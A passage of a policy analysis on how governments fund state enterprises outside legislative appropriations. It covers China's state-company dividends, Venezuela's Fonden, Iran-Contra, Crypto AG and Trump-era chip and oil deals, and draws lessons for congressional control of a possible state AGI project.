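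Much more of the money now reaches the general budget. In 2025 the central state capital budget had 396 billion yuan available, including a little left over from 2024. The government transferred 240 billion of this to the general budget, spent 130 billion from the capital budget itself and carried the other 26 billion into 2026. The budget the legislature originally approved left only about 90 billion for the transfer, so nearly all the extra money from the higher rates went to general spending. For 2026 the Ministry of Finance plans to transfer 250 billion yuan and spend 148 billion, with more new capital for central companies.

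Suppose a state power company makes 100 yuan after tax. It keeps 65 and hands over 35. Under the 2026 plan, about 22 of those 35 go to the general budget, and the other 13 go mostly to state companies and national strategic projects. State industry as a whole therefore keeps control of up to 78 of the 100 yuan.

The National People's Congress votes on the state capital budget, but not on the 65 yuan that the company keeps. It has never rejected a government budget, so its vote is a much weaker check than a vote in the US House of Representatives.

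The government also shares the companies' wealth by giving some of their shares to the social security fund. 郭 (2025) reports in *央企发挥国民经济“压舱石”作用 高标准履行社会责任* that central companies had transferred shares worth 1.2 trillion yuan. The returns help pay pensions without requiring a larger payment from the company every year, but pensioners benefit only if the company pays dividends or the fund sells the shares.

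### How the party controls the managers

In 2007, the party's personnel office, the Organization Department, directly appointed the heads of about fifty of SASAC's 152 companies. These executives ranked as ministers, and final approval came from the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven to nine men who run the country. SASAC appointed the heads of the other hundred or so.

An executive's next job also depends on the party. In November 2004 the party moved senior executives between China's three main phone companies, which were supposed to compete with one another. Success can also lead to government office. Zhang Yuzhuo used to run the oil company Sinopec, and *张玉卓 深化国资国企改革* (2024) describes him as SASAC's chairman and a member of the party's Central Committee. A manager with such prospects has a strong reason to please the leadership, even if the company needs no money from the budget.

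The party also has its own organisation inside each company. Under a draft revision of the state assets law, *中华人民共和国企业国有资产法(修订草案)* (2026), this organisation plays a leading role and discusses major business decisions. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* dates the draft's first reading to late April 2026. Governments would continue to set how much wholly owned companies pay in dividends, while people's congresses would approve how that money is spent.

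Party inspectors visit the companies, interview staff and look for corruption and disobedience. In early 2015 they inspected 26 central companies in one round. The party's discipline commission can detain executives before prosecutors bring charges, even executives who have run very profitable companies. Jiang Jiemin ran China National Petroleum, one of the most profitable companies in the country, and then became head of SASAC. Investigators detained him within months, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to 16 years in prison for crimes that included bribery.

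This control doesn't necessarily make managers spend well. SASAC's chairman in the 2000s wanted fewer than 100 companies and told each one to become a leader in its industry or face a takeover. Managers who lost their companies would also lose their rank, so they rushed to expand. The World Bank worried that managers with too much cash would overinvest, and the state's own personnel policy encouraged them to.

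Rich companies can also influence the people who are supposed to control them. In September 2007 the struggling airline China Eastern agreed to sell 24% of its shares to Singapore Airlines and Singapore's state investment fund. The State Council had approved the deal, and so had SASAC, which owned the parent companies of all three big Chinese airlines. Air China didn't want a strong new competitor, and its parent company fought the sale. On December 28 the party promoted Air China's head, Li Jiaxiang, to run the aviation regulator. Eleven days later, China Eastern's outside shareholders, including Air China, voted the deal down.

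Naughton infers that somebody on the Politburo Standing Committee had come to prefer Air China's plan. The share price had also doubled since the two sides set their terms, so shareholders had a good financial reason to refuse them. Still, a company had defeated the agency that was supposed to own it, though it needed the support of more senior politicians to do so. Its wealth gave its managers influence within the party without making them independent of it.

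Defenders of the Chinese system could say that managers need both freedom and discipline. *Effective Discipline with Adequate Autonomy*, a later World Bank note (Zhang and Wang 2014), argues that dividends should restrain insiders while leaving them enough autonomy to run the business. China relied on its control over appointments for much of that restraint. This probably did more to keep managers loyal than to make them careful with money, because party investigators can detect bribes more easily than bad investments.

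It also did little to make the enterprises accountable to the public. Party inspectors report to the party leadership, which can ignore a problem or punish a manager for political reasons, and no outside body can overrule it. As with TVA's board, a president who controlled the managers of an AGI project could decide what the project built, even if Congress took 35% of its profits.

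## How Venezuela's presidency took control of oil revenue

Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, had to fight for control of the national oil company, PDVSA, whereas China's Communist Party chose the heads of its largest state companies from the start. When Chávez took office in 1999, PDVSA's managers had moved profits abroad to keep them from politicians. By early 2003 he had defeated those managers, and within three years he was spending billions of dollars of oil money without a vote by the National Assembly, the country's legislature.

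### The strike and the dismissals

In early 2002 Chávez appointed a board he trusted at PDVSA, and in April he fired several PDVSA executives by name on live television. Days later, after a huge opposition march, military officers removed him from office, but loyal soldiers brought him back within two days. In December PDVSA's managers and much of its staff began a two-month strike to force him out. Oil exports nearly stopped, but Chávez stayed in office. He then fired the managers and half the company's staff, according to *Chavez's oil-fed fund obscures Venezuela money trail* (Ellsworth and Chinea, Reuters, 2012).

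The old managers ran a publicly owned company and used it to try to bring down an elected president, so it is hard to see them simply as victims. Their control of the country's main source of income gave them the power to try this, but it couldn't save their jobs once Chávez had shown he could survive two months without the money.

PDVSA lost much of its expertise with them, as well as people who might have objected to what came next. In late 2004 the oil minister, Rafael Ramírez, also became president of PDVSA, so he now ran the company he was supposed to supervise for the government. In 2011 retired oil workers protested in the streets because PDVSA's pension fund had lost nearly half a billion dollars in a fraudulent investment scheme, according to *Pension scandal shakes up Venezuelan oil giant* (Parraga and Wallis, 2011).

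### Social programmes paid for by the oil company

From 2003 PDVSA paid directly for many of Chávez's new social programmes, known as missions. They brought Cuban doctors, literacy classes and cheap food to poor neighbourhoods. In 2004 the company also set up a fund of about $2 billion for housing, roads and other public works.

PDVSA now paid the bills itself, with money that would normally have gone to the treasury as taxes for the Assembly to allocate. The missions probably helped Chávez win the August 2004 vote on whether to remove him from office, which he won with 59%.

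These extra duties hurt PDVSA's oil business. The company came to employ more than 100,000 people, more than twice as many as before the strike, but produced less oil.

### How the central bank's dollars became a development fund

PDVSA used to sell most of the dollars it earned to the central bank for bolívares, the national currency. The bank kept the dollars as reserves to pay for imports and support the currency. In 2005 the Assembly passed a law that sent all "excess" reserves to a new fund for social spending, according to Euromoney. PDVSA could also pay the fund any dollars it didn't need to exchange for bolívares. Chávez said the reserves would pay for trains, hospitals and schools. By September the central bank had moved the first $3 billion, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela central bank transfers US$3bn*.

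Critics objected that the reserves weren't spare money. Suppose PDVSA sells $100 to the central bank and pays the bolívares it gets to the government as tax, and the government spends them on teachers' wages. If the central bank then gives $40 of that $100 to the fund, the government can spend part of the same oil income a second time. This has little effect on domestic prices if the fund buys foreign machinery, but raises them if the fund changes the dollars back into bolívares to pay local builders. *Chavez’ “Developement Fund” Fonden* (2012), a post on The Devil's Excrement, a blog fiercely critical of Chávez, says the government had planned to buy mostly equipment but soon spent the money inside Venezuela too.

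The National Development Fund, or Fonden, was a corporation owned by the finance ministry, so few of the reporting rules for government agencies applied to it. Ellsworth and Chinea report that Chávez approved projects, a board of his closest allies looked at them, and ministries then spent the money much as they would an appropriation, except that the Assembly hadn't granted it. Ramírez sat on the board too, so he was in charge of the company that paid into the fund, the ministry that regulated the company, and part of the fund itself.

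Fonden received $14.9 billion in its first 11 months, $10.3 billion of it from the central bank and the rest from PDVSA. US Embassy in Caracas' *BRV Releases National Development Fund Financials* (2006) summarises the finance minister's presentation that gave these figures. By then the fund had spent $6.1 billion. Health projects got $447 million and housing $91 million, while $3.5 billion went to finance, which the embassy presumed mostly meant buying Argentine government debt. A tabloid newspaper published Fonden's first balance sheet that August, but the embassy couldn't find it on the fund's website or the finance ministry's.

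### Windfall levies and the budget price

In 2008 the Assembly created a levy on oil exports that took half of the price above $70 a barrel and 60% of the price above $100. The money went to Fonden. In April 2011 Chávez replaced it by decree with a much heavier levy. An outgoing Assembly full of his supporters had given him the power to make laws for 18 months, just before opposition members took their seats.

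The new levy worked alongside an old budget trick. Each year the government based the revenue estimate it gave the Assembly on a very low oil price. The 2012 budget, for example, assumed $50 a barrel, while Venezuela's oil sold for about $100. Members could debate how to spend only that estimated revenue. The government could ask them to approve spending some of the rest during the year, but the 2011 decree sent much of it straight to Fonden. The levy took 20% of the price between the budget figure and $70, and 80% to 95% of the part above $70.

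At a budget price of $40 and a market price of $90, Fonden got $6 from the first part and $16 from the second, or $22 a barrel. If the budget had assumed $60, Fonden would have got $18. A low forecast therefore hid income from the Assembly and raised the fund's share. State governors and mayors also lost money, because the constitution entitled them to a share of ordinary revenue and Fonden's money didn't count as ordinary revenue.

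*La caja negra de la riqueza de Venezuela* (Cardozo Uzcátegui, 2025) reproduces the ministry's yearly figures for the fund's income. Adding them up by source shows how much the fund came to depend on these levies.

| Fonden's income, $ billion | 2005–2010 | 2011–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank reserves | 37.9 | 11.0 | 48.9 |
| Payments from PDVSA | 23.0 | 7.4 | 30.4 |
| Windfall levies | 5.8 | 49.9 | 55.7 |
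| Repaid loans | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **67.0** | **68.9** | **135.9** |

In the first six years, most of the money came from reserves that the Assembly had released by law. In the next five years, 72% came from windfall levies, and nearly all of that was collected under rules that Chávez had first issued by decree.

An AGI project could get the same result from an honest forecast. Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Someone who expected it to triple would have predicted $13.5 billion for 2026, but the company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of that year. If Congress limited a project's spending to the forecast amount but let a separate fund keep any income above it, the fund could easily end up with more than half the money.

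### Was Fonden constitutional?

Article 314 of Venezuela's constitution forbids spending that the budget law does not provide for. The government can spend more during the year only if the Assembly authorises it. In *9,621,334,845.49 vs. 314*, the opposition blog Caracas Chronicles put Fonden's 2010 spending at about $9.6 billion and considered all of it unconstitutional. That amount was almost 18% of government spending at the official exchange rate and over a third at the black-market rate.

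The government could argue that Fonden was a company and that the Assembly had agreed to its income by law. That might have been enough in the United States, because Venezuela's 2005 law identified a source of money, the excess reserves, and purposes such as health, education and "special and strategic" situations. But article 314 is stricter than the US Constitution and requires the spending itself to be in the budget, so on a plain reading the critics were right. No Venezuelan court stopped the fund, though, and Chávez's allies had enlarged the Supreme Court in 2004 and filled the new seats.

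### A project list $29 billion short

In April 2011 Carlos Ramos, an opposition member of the Assembly's committee on public accounts, asked the finance minister, Jorge Giordani, for a list of Fonden's projects. Three weeks later Giordani sent about 30 printed pages covering 140 projects. They listed the amount awarded to each and what Fonden had paid out so far, with awards totaling $69.4 billion.

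Ramos's office typed the figures into a spreadsheet. The 140 awards totaled $40.1 billion, which left a gap of $29.3 billion, as Caracas Chronicles' *How exactly do you misplace $29,342,391,393.66?* explains. In August, Ramos wrote to Giordani to ask about the gap.

The total was probably right and the list incomplete. Miguel Octavio, who writes The Devil's Excrement, added up the figures that the central bank, PDVSA and Fonden had published and found that Fonden had received $69.8 billion. The ministry's later figures are close, at $67.0 billion to the end of 2010.

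But the gap in the project list does not prove theft. Pallais (2011), in *Venezuela's Vanishing Billions*, writes that nearly $30 billion "is missing" and that Chávez appears to have sent some of it to political allies abroad. The people who found the gap were more careful. In *Is $29 billion missing from Hugo Chavez's Fonden development fund?*, a post reprinted by the Christian Science Monitor, Octavio asks whether officials had removed projects, invented the total or been sloppy. Caracas Chronicles guessed that someone had deleted $29 billion worth of embarrassing projects, but admitted that it could have been incompetence.

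The list still contained some very embarrassing projects, which weakens the theory that others were deleted. Almost $16 billion of the $40 billion had gone to the oil and energy ministry, and over $6 billion of that to joint commissions with Cuba, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Where does Fonden money go?* (2011). Anyone cleaning up the list would surely have removed these first. Angola's missing $32 billion is another reason for caution, because much of it turned out to be spending on the government's behalf.

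The gap shows that the Assembly couldn't tell where 42% of the money had gone. It learned even this only because one member asked and his assistant added up the figures.

### What Reuters found, and the case for speed

By September 2012 Fonden had taken in close to $100 billion. It paid for nearly a third of all investment in Venezuela and half of public investment. Ellsworth and Chinea visited some of Fonden's projects. At Pulpaca, a planned newsprint factory, they found a warehouse, cleared land and two billboards of Chávez. The company had spent nearly $530 million and said it needed another $1.4 billion. In the city of Barquisimeto, vines were growing inside new buses from a transit project that had received $301 million.

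Fonden also broke its own rules. Its 2007 instructions barred it from buying buildings, vehicles or company shares, but it later spent nearly $700 million on shares in companies that Chávez was nationalising and set aside $46 million for an embassy building in Moscow. It put spare cash into risky securities, including some from Lehman Brothers, the American bank that collapsed in 2008, and never disclosed how much it lost on them.

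Chávez wanted to bypass a slow bureaucracy while oil prices were high, which was not unreasonable, since earlier governments had wasted or stolen much of the oil income of the 1970s through the normal channels. Fonden did build hospitals, housing and public transport. One patient at a new hospital near a Caracas slum told Reuters that the hospital showed that people who accused Chávez of throwing money away were lying. The official poverty rate roughly halved between 2003 and 2011, though the large rise in oil prices would have helped any government reduce poverty.

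The Assembly was hardly an obstacle to Chávez, which weakens the argument that he needed Fonden to spend quickly. Opposition parties boycotted the December 2005 election, so his supporters won every seat and would have passed almost any budget he sent them. Fonden helped him more by keeping spending secret than by saving time. It also continued to provide money after the opposition returned to the Assembly in 2011. But legislative approval did not guarantee sensible spending. The Assembly itself approved $305 million for Pulpaca around the time the project was stalling.

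### The China fund

From 2007 Venezuela also borrowed heavily from China and repaid in oil, much as Angola did. China put about $30 billion into a joint fund in three tranches and another $20 billion into a second fund in 2010, according to *el joropo del dragon* by CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism.

China had more say over this money than Venezuela's legislature did. Caracas Chronicles' *Missing the Point of Fonden* (2014) says special rules applied to the China fund and the Chinese embassy helped to enforce them. It calls these rules "far more invasive" than the conditions the International Monetary Fund sets for its loans. Cardozo Uzcátegui disagrees and thinks neither country supervised the fund clearly. Both could be partly right, because a lender that gets its oil on time and sees its own country's companies win the contracts has little reason to care whether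 a Venezuelan railway opens.

### How much was stolen?

In a study in the first 2026 issue of the Colombian journal *Opera*, Cardozo Uzcátegui estimates that Venezuela lost between $60 billion and $105 billion to "illicit extraction" from 2005 to 2025. The study covers Fonden, the China fund and Bandes, the state development bank that managed the China fund.

The method is simple. The study takes $174.9 billion that Fonden had committed to projects and $36 billion that the China fund had handled, and assumes that 30% to 50% of each was stolen. It then adds $100 million to $500 million for Bandes:

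- low estimate: 0.3 × (174.9 + 36) + 0.1 = $63.4 billion
- high estimate: 0.5 × (174.9 + 36) + 0.5 = $105.9 billion

The range depends on the 30% and 50% rates, which the study doesn't derive from cases or audits. The study mentions testing rates from 20% to 60%, which would widen the range to about $42 billion to $127 billion.

The base is also doubtful because it uses Fonden's commitments, which were $39 billion more than the $135.9 billion of income shown in the study's own table. Fonden can't have lost money it never received. If its income is used instead, the same percentages give $52 billion to $86 billion for all three bodies.

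The study also gives a "confirmed" minimum of $29 billion, but officials gave no adequate explanation for $28.8 billion of this, and less than $170 million comes from criminal cases. The study contains an arithmetic error as well. PDVSA transferred $44.2 billion to Fonden, and $18.7 billion of that went to identified projects. This should leave $25.4 billion unexplained, but the study reports $24.4 billion.

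A regression in the study links transfers to Fonden with falling central bank reserves. Many of the transfers came out of those reserves, so the link is nearly true by definition and doesn't show whether money was stolen. The finding that Fonden completed only 35% of its 781 projects doesn't show this either, because a government can abandon projects without any theft.

There was certainly theft on a huge scale. Alejandro Andrade, Venezuela's national treasurer from 2007 to 2010, admitted in a US court to taking more than $1 billion in bribes for steering currency deals to favoured businessmen. The true total for the three funds might be as high as the study suggests, or higher, but nobody can work it out from the published accounts. A legislature that had received proper accounts could have known the total within a year or two.

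### Oil money and disclosure in 2026

Fonden's income all but stopped after 2014 as the oil price fell. Oil production dropped from 3.2 million barrels a day in 2008 to 0.34 million in 2020. US sanctions explain part of the drop, but so do the years in which PDVSA spent its money elsewhere instead of investing in its wells.

Since US forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the money from Venezuela's oil exports has first gone into an account that the US Treasury manages. The accounting firm KPMG found that $12.26 billion had come in by September 30 and that almost all of it had gone back to Venezuela, according to KSL's *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*. Most of it went through commercial banks, which sold the dollars to people and businesses. The public version of KPMG's report does not name the 20 companies that bought the oil and gold.

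The interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, has set up a public website on oil and mining income. *Pdta Delcy Rodriguez destina el 99% de la inversión* (2026), from the ruling party, PSUV, reports income of $15.6 billion from January to November and spending of $14.86 billion. Public-sector wages and pensions made up 99% of the spending and 94% of the income, although the party states that they received $99 of every $100 earned. About $740 million remained unspent.

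These figures are more regular than any Fonden published, but they divide the spending into only two categories: wages and pensions, and running the government. Giordani's list, though faulty, named 140 projects. In August the anti-corruption group Transparencia Venezuela complained that the handling of the oil money was opaque and asked PDVSA for a detailed account of its 2026 exports, according to Infobae's *Exigen a Delcy Rodríguez precisar cuánto recibió* (2026).

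The legislature's role has hardly changed. On October 14 the government sent the Assembly its 2027 budget (Ciudad CCS, *Presupuesto 2027 prioriza la economía y el bienestar social*). A week later Jorge Rodríguez, who is the president's brother and became head of the Assembly in 2021, said that under the constitution only the executive decides how to use oil income (Farnetano, 2026, *Jorge Rodríguez*). This claim is difficult to reconcile with article 314 of the constitution.

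### Managers first, then the money

PDVSA's old managers were independent of politicians only as long as they kept their jobs. When Chávez replaced them, he took over a company that was used to deciding for itself how much money to hand over to the government, and he benefited from that habit. If all the oil income had gone through the budget in 2003, he could have used PDVSA to distribute jobs and contracts, but he would still have needed the Assembly's vote to spend the rest.

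That vote might not have stopped him, because his supporters controlled the Assembly until the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in December 2015. The following year, the Supreme Court let Maduro pass a budget without the Assembly's approval. A legislature's legal control over money has little effect if the courts won't enforce it. Still, regular budgets would have forced the government to publish its plans for the money it spent in secret, and even a small opposition can use such information, as Ramos did.

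A US president could take the same two steps with a self-financing AGI project. The first is easy, as Trump's dismissals at TVA showed. The second would be hard at TVA because it has to keep its income mostly for the power business. A president would have far more freedom over the income of an AGI project with a vaguer purpose, such as strengthening the country's position in AI. Congress could guard against this by making the project's right to spend its own income lapse whenever a president dismisses a director. The president could still choose the managers, but they would then need both chambers to approve any funding.

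## How US administrations have raised and spent money outside appropriations

American presidents have raised money that Congress didn't vote for, but they couldn't always spend it. Under Ronald Reagan, White House staff secretly sold government missiles and used some of the proceeds for a war that Congress had refused to fund. Donald Trump's administration has openly taken a stake in Intel, a cut of chip sales to China and control of Venezuela's oil money. Of the three, only the oil money appears to have paid for anything without a vote in Congress.

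### A self-financing organisation for covert operations

The Reagan administration supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress banned military aid to them from October 1984 to October 1986, according to the *Executive Summary* of the report by Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who later investigated the affair. Oliver North, a marine officer on the National Security Council staff, kept them supplied anyway. Saudi Arabia gave the contras $32 million. Richard Secord, a retired air force general, and a business partner, Albert Hakim, bought weapons and sold them to the contras at a profit. They later added planes, a ship and a secret airstrip in Costa Rica to the operation, which Secord called "the Enterprise".

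North told Congress that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had wanted a permanent overseas body that was "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies" and could carry out other operations too. Walsh's chapter *The Flow of Funds* quotes this account. Casey had died before North testified and couldn't confirm it, and North had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the Enterprise did work much as North described.

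Its best source of income was Iran, to which the administration secretly sold missiles in 1986 in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. The Pentagon transferred the missiles to the CIA at cost, as the law allows between agencies, and Secord resold them as the CIA's agent. That January, an Iranian middleman agreed to pay $10,000 each for a first batch of 1,000 anti-tank missiles, which Secord delivered in February. The Pentagon charged $3,700 per missile, and North told the Pentagon and the CIA that Secord was getting only $6,000. Walsh's chapter *The Enterprise and Its Finances* traces the money from each sale.

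| Sales in 1986, $ million | Buyers paid | US government received | Direct expenses | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: 1,000 anti-tank missiles | 10.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| May: anti-aircraft parts for Iran, missiles for Israel | 16.7 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| October: 500 anti-tank missiles | 3.6 | 2.0 | under 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **30.3** | **12.2** | **2.1** | **about 16** |

Some of the figures are approximate, so the columns don't add up exactly. The surplus didn't appear in the Pentagon's own accounts, because the Pentagon had recovered its costs.

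The missiles belonged to the United States, so the $16 million did too. Walsh could prove that $3.6 million of it went to the contras. He subtracted the $3.1 million that donors had given for the contras from the $6.7 million that the Enterprise spent on them after the February sale. The true amount was probably at least $1.1 million higher. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Edwin Meese, the attorney general, had at first suggested $10 million to $30 million.

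The contras therefore got perhaps a quarter of the surplus. Nobody had agreed in advance what Secord should earn, and the Enterprise kept its money from all sources in the same Swiss accounts. The operation was meant to free the president's policy from Congress, but it also enriched the people who ran it. Between April 1985 and September 1986, the Enterprise's members and associates drew $4.6 million in profits from selling arms to the contras. In one case they paid suppliers $3.1 million for weapons, sold them to the CIA for $1.2 million, and still shared out $861,000 as "profit". The CIA said it didn't know whose weapons it was buying.

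### How the Enterprise came apart

Members of Congress asked repeatedly about the supply flights, and officials misled them. Unhappy customers and creditors did the most to expose the money. In June 1986 the Iranians obtained an American price list for the anti-aircraft parts. North had charged 3.7 times the true cost, and the middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, had raised the price again to $24 million. The Iranians refused to pay, so Ghorbanifar couldn't fully repay the financiers who had advanced $15 million. In October one of those financiers, Adnan Khashoggi, had an acquaintance warn Casey that Canadian investors might sue and reveal everything. Khashoggi later called this a ploy to get the money back.

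On October 5, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured a survivor, Eugene Hasenfus. The arms sales became public on November 3. Later that month the administration announced that some of the proceeds had gone to the contras, and Switzerland froze accounts holding $7.8 million. Reagan denied knowing of any surplus.

Walsh's most serious charge was that North, Secord, Hakim and the national security adviser, John Poindexter, had conspired to turn government property into a slush fund. Secrecy, which had hidden the operation while it was running, also kept this charge from being decided by a jury. The judge ruled that North's defence needed certain classified information, the administration refused to release it, and Walsh had to drop the central counts in January 1989. Secord and Hakim pleaded guilty to lesser crimes, and one of the Enterprise's shell companies pleaded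 guilty to stealing government property. North and Poindexter were convicted on other charges, but appeals courts overturned their convictions because Congress had given them immunity to testify. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials.

As the ban on aid was ending, Congress approved $100 million for the contras, about 28 times the diversion that Walsh could prove. North and Secord saw a chance to get appropriated money for Casey's self-financing organisation. They tried to get the CIA to buy their supply operation, which they valued at about $4.1 million, or rent it for $311,500 a month.

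### Crypto AG's profits

The CIA's business in Switzerland, Crypto AG, lasted much longer. The company sold cipher machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement to run it together, according to DW. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. In some years, about 40% of the foreign government cables that US codebreakers decoded came from Crypto's machines, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald.

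Crypto's customers were thus paying to be spied on, and the company made millions of dollars in profit. According to a German internal history cited in Wccftech's *How CIA read encrypted communications of allies and enemies*, the BND did the accounts each year and handed the CIA its share in cash in an underground car park. Both agencies spent the money on other operations. The published reports don't identify those operations, so outsiders can't tell whether Congress would have funded them.

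The sums were probably small by the CIA's standards. Crypto's sales in 1975 were about 51 million Swiss francs, or roughly $20 million, so each agency's share of the profit can't have been more than a few million dollars. The Americans kept reminding the Germans that they were running an intelligence operation, not a business. The CIA later bought out the BND and kept running the company until 2018, when it sold the company's assets, according to Gulf News' *How CIA-owned company spied on allies, adversaries for half century*.

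The CIA controlled Crypto for nearly half a century, while the Enterprise sold missiles to Iran for less than a year. Crypto's customers paid ordinary prices for a product they thought they understood, and had no angry creditors who might complain to the press. A secretly owned AI company could collect far more information than Crypto did, since people type their plans, contracts and worries into chatbots. But a company that needs $40 billion a year for computing has investors, auditors and landlords who want to know who owns it. A small firm that resells access to other companies' models would be a more plausible front, but it wouldn't earn enough to train a leading model.

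### The law on cover businesses

In August 1991 Congress passed a law that lets the Defense Department run businesses as cover for collecting intelligence abroad. The secretary of defense may authorise companies, leases, bank accounts and the sale of goods if they are needed to keep intelligence work secure (*Title 10* of the U.S. Code, from section 431 on). For example, a military spy posing as a shipping agent may need an office, staff and real customers.

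Such a business may use its income for "necessary and reasonable expenses", but only the minimum it needs to operate securely. It must pay the rest into the Treasury. The CIA spent Crypto's profits on other operations, but the department can't do this with a cover company's surplus. An organisation inside the department must audit the money at least once a year and report the results to the defence and intelligence committees of Congress by December 31.

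The secretary can waive laws on how agencies are managed if obeying them might expose an operation. For example, a cover company that followed federal purchasing rules would look odd to its suppliers. The U.S. Code also bars the businesses from intelligence activities not otherwise authorised, and from most sales to the Defense Department inside the United States. A 2012 draft, *Revision of Secretary of Defense Authority to Engage in Commercial Activities*, would have let them support military operations abroad as well as intelligence collection, but the current text doesn't include this.

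The department may not start new cover businesses after December 31, 2028, but Congress has moved this deadline eleven times. The deadline applies only to starting a business, so existing ones can presumably continue.

The 1991 law covers the Defense Department but not the CIA. Another statute applies to intelligence agencies generally. Unless a different law makes an exception, they can spend money that Congress didn't appropriate only on activities they report to congressional committees. So Congress has accepted that intelligence agencies will sometimes earn money, and has mostly tried to ensure that a few of its members know about it.

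An AGI project couldn't easily use the law on cover businesses, because its purpose would have to be protecting intelligence work abroad. The rule on surpluses might be less of an obstacle than it looks, though. A cover company has to behave like a normal business in its industry, and AI developers normally spend everything they earn on the next model. If the department ran an AI developer as a cover company, it could argue that a $1 billion training run was a necessary expense. The auditors would then have to decide whether the cover required such a capable model.

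### Intel shares and chip sales

The government acquired its Intel shares in August 2025 with money Congress had already appropriated for chip factories in the CHIPS Act of 2022. Intel was still owed $8.9 billion under two awards, and the administration paid this money in return for shares. The legal basis was probably the Commerce Department's power under the act to make "other transactions" as well as ordinary grants. It is debatable whether that power covers buying part of a company, since Congress had approved the money for factories and had not been asked about buying shares.

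The Commerce Department holds the shares but can't pay anyone with them. If it sold them, the cash would normally go to the Treasury under the miscellaneous receipts rule. Even if the shares sold for $20 billion, a profit of $11.1 billion, the department would still have to ask Congress for more money. The Congressional Research Service lists several similar deals made since then, including $2 billion invested in nine quantum computing companies and $874 million in seven chip companies.

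A president could use this method to start a state AGI project by converting grants that Congress had already approved into a controlling stake in a developer. The developer could then keep its own revenue, because the government doesn't turn a company into a federal agency just by buying some of its shares. But if the government took control and gave the developer orders, the law against setting up or acquiring a corporation to act for an agency would become a serious problem.

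The chip-sale payments have a weaker legal basis. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in exchange for export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The administration could argue that the companies volunteered, but they had little power to refuse because they couldn't sell the chips without a licence. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

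In December 2025, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a better chip to China in exchange for a 25% share of the sales. The following month, the administration put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, under a law on imports and national security. The chips are made in Taiwan, so if they pass through the United States on their way to China, the government can collect its share when they arrive. A tariff on imports looks much safer in court than a charge on exports, even if the effect is similar.

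Charging the money as a customs duty also means that it goes to the Treasury. On $10 billion of chips, the government would collect $2.5 billion, none of which would go to the budgets of the officials who negotiated the deal. An administration that wanted computing power for a state project might do better to ask Nvidia for chips than for cash, but accepting them without legal authority would probably count as augmentation.

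### Who controls Venezuela's oil money

The administration has much more freedom with Venezuela's oil income. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the first $500 million from oil sales went through an account in Qatar. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that month that $300 million of it had gone on to Venezuela. By February officials had decided to use US Treasury accounts instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela’s Oil Industry*.

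The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14373* (2026) sets out the legal theory. The president declared a national emergency on the ground that Venezuela's creditors might seize the money. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide control over foreign property in an emergency. The order states that the money belongs to Venezuela and that the United States only holds it as custodian. The Treasury must make payments as the secretary of state instructs, and the payments are supposed to serve public purposes on Venezuela's behalf. The order also declares void any court process to seize the money.

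The miscellaneous receipts rule doesn't cover money that belongs to someone else, so the executive branch can direct billions of dollars without an appropriation, provided that the money really belongs to Venezuela and Venezuela's government really consents. That government depends on Washington for its oil exports and sends the State Department monthly budget requests, so its consent is a weak check.

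In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the same emergency law doesn't let a president impose tariffs. The order has a stronger legal basis because the oil money isn't a tax and the law does mention controlling transactions in foreign property. It is also unclear who could challenge the order. Creditors have the clearest financial interest, but the order was written to block their claims.

Congress spent most of the year trying to find out how much Venezuelan oil money there was. In April a State Department official testified that the department had approved about $3 billion in payments but didn't know how much was left in the accounts. In July the *Financial Times* estimated from shipping data and oil prices that the United States had taken in more than $13 billion. Xinhua's *Trump administration faces scrutiny over Venezuelan oil revenue* (2026) reports that Venezuela's public website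 showed a single transfer of $300 million, and that members of both parties were asking for more transparency. In August the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee widened an inquiry, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Escalates Investigation into Trump Administration Venezuelan Oil Management* (2026). However, a minority party can't issue subpoenas on its own.

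On September 15 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told another House committee that the United States controlled Venezuelan assets besides the oil money. He gave no total and said an audit was under way (Curaçao Chronicle, *Bessent Says U.S. Controls Broader Portfolio of Venezuelan Assets*). On November 12 the State Department published a KPMG report that SEJ's *US Handled $12 Billion in Venezuelan Oil Revenues, Secret Report Shows* (2026) had described as confidential that morning.

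KPMG's total of $12.26 billion through September is less than the *Financial Times* estimated two months earlier, though discounts and late payments might explain the gap. Only $168.6 million was left in the account. Most of the money went back to Venezuela through commercial banks, but about $133 million went directly to suppliers, including $5 million to a Miami law firm and nearly $24 million for dialysis and coal-mining equipment, according to the Associated Press.

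So the administration has spent this money without Congress, but those figures don't suggest that it spent much of it on its own projects. It has gained power over a foreign government, which can't pay its teachers without the State Department's approval. There are still concerns about where the money ends up. According to *Venezuela Oil Fund Transfers Raise Bank AML Concerns, NYT Says* (Kurunç, 2026), Citibank and another American bank, Erebor, were among those reported on December 1 to have raised money-laundering concerns about the transfers. The Treasury denied telling banks to ignore the rules.

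### What an AGI project could copy

The custody arrangement would be the most useful model for a president who wanted to fund an AGI project without Congress. Suppose a rich ally puts $10 billion into a Treasury account to be spent on its behalf, and the secretary of state directs that the money be spent on chips. The ally owns the chips, but they sit in a data centre in Texas and the state project uses them most of the time. In return, the ally gets early access to the models. The project never receives any money, so it has none to hand over to the Treasury.

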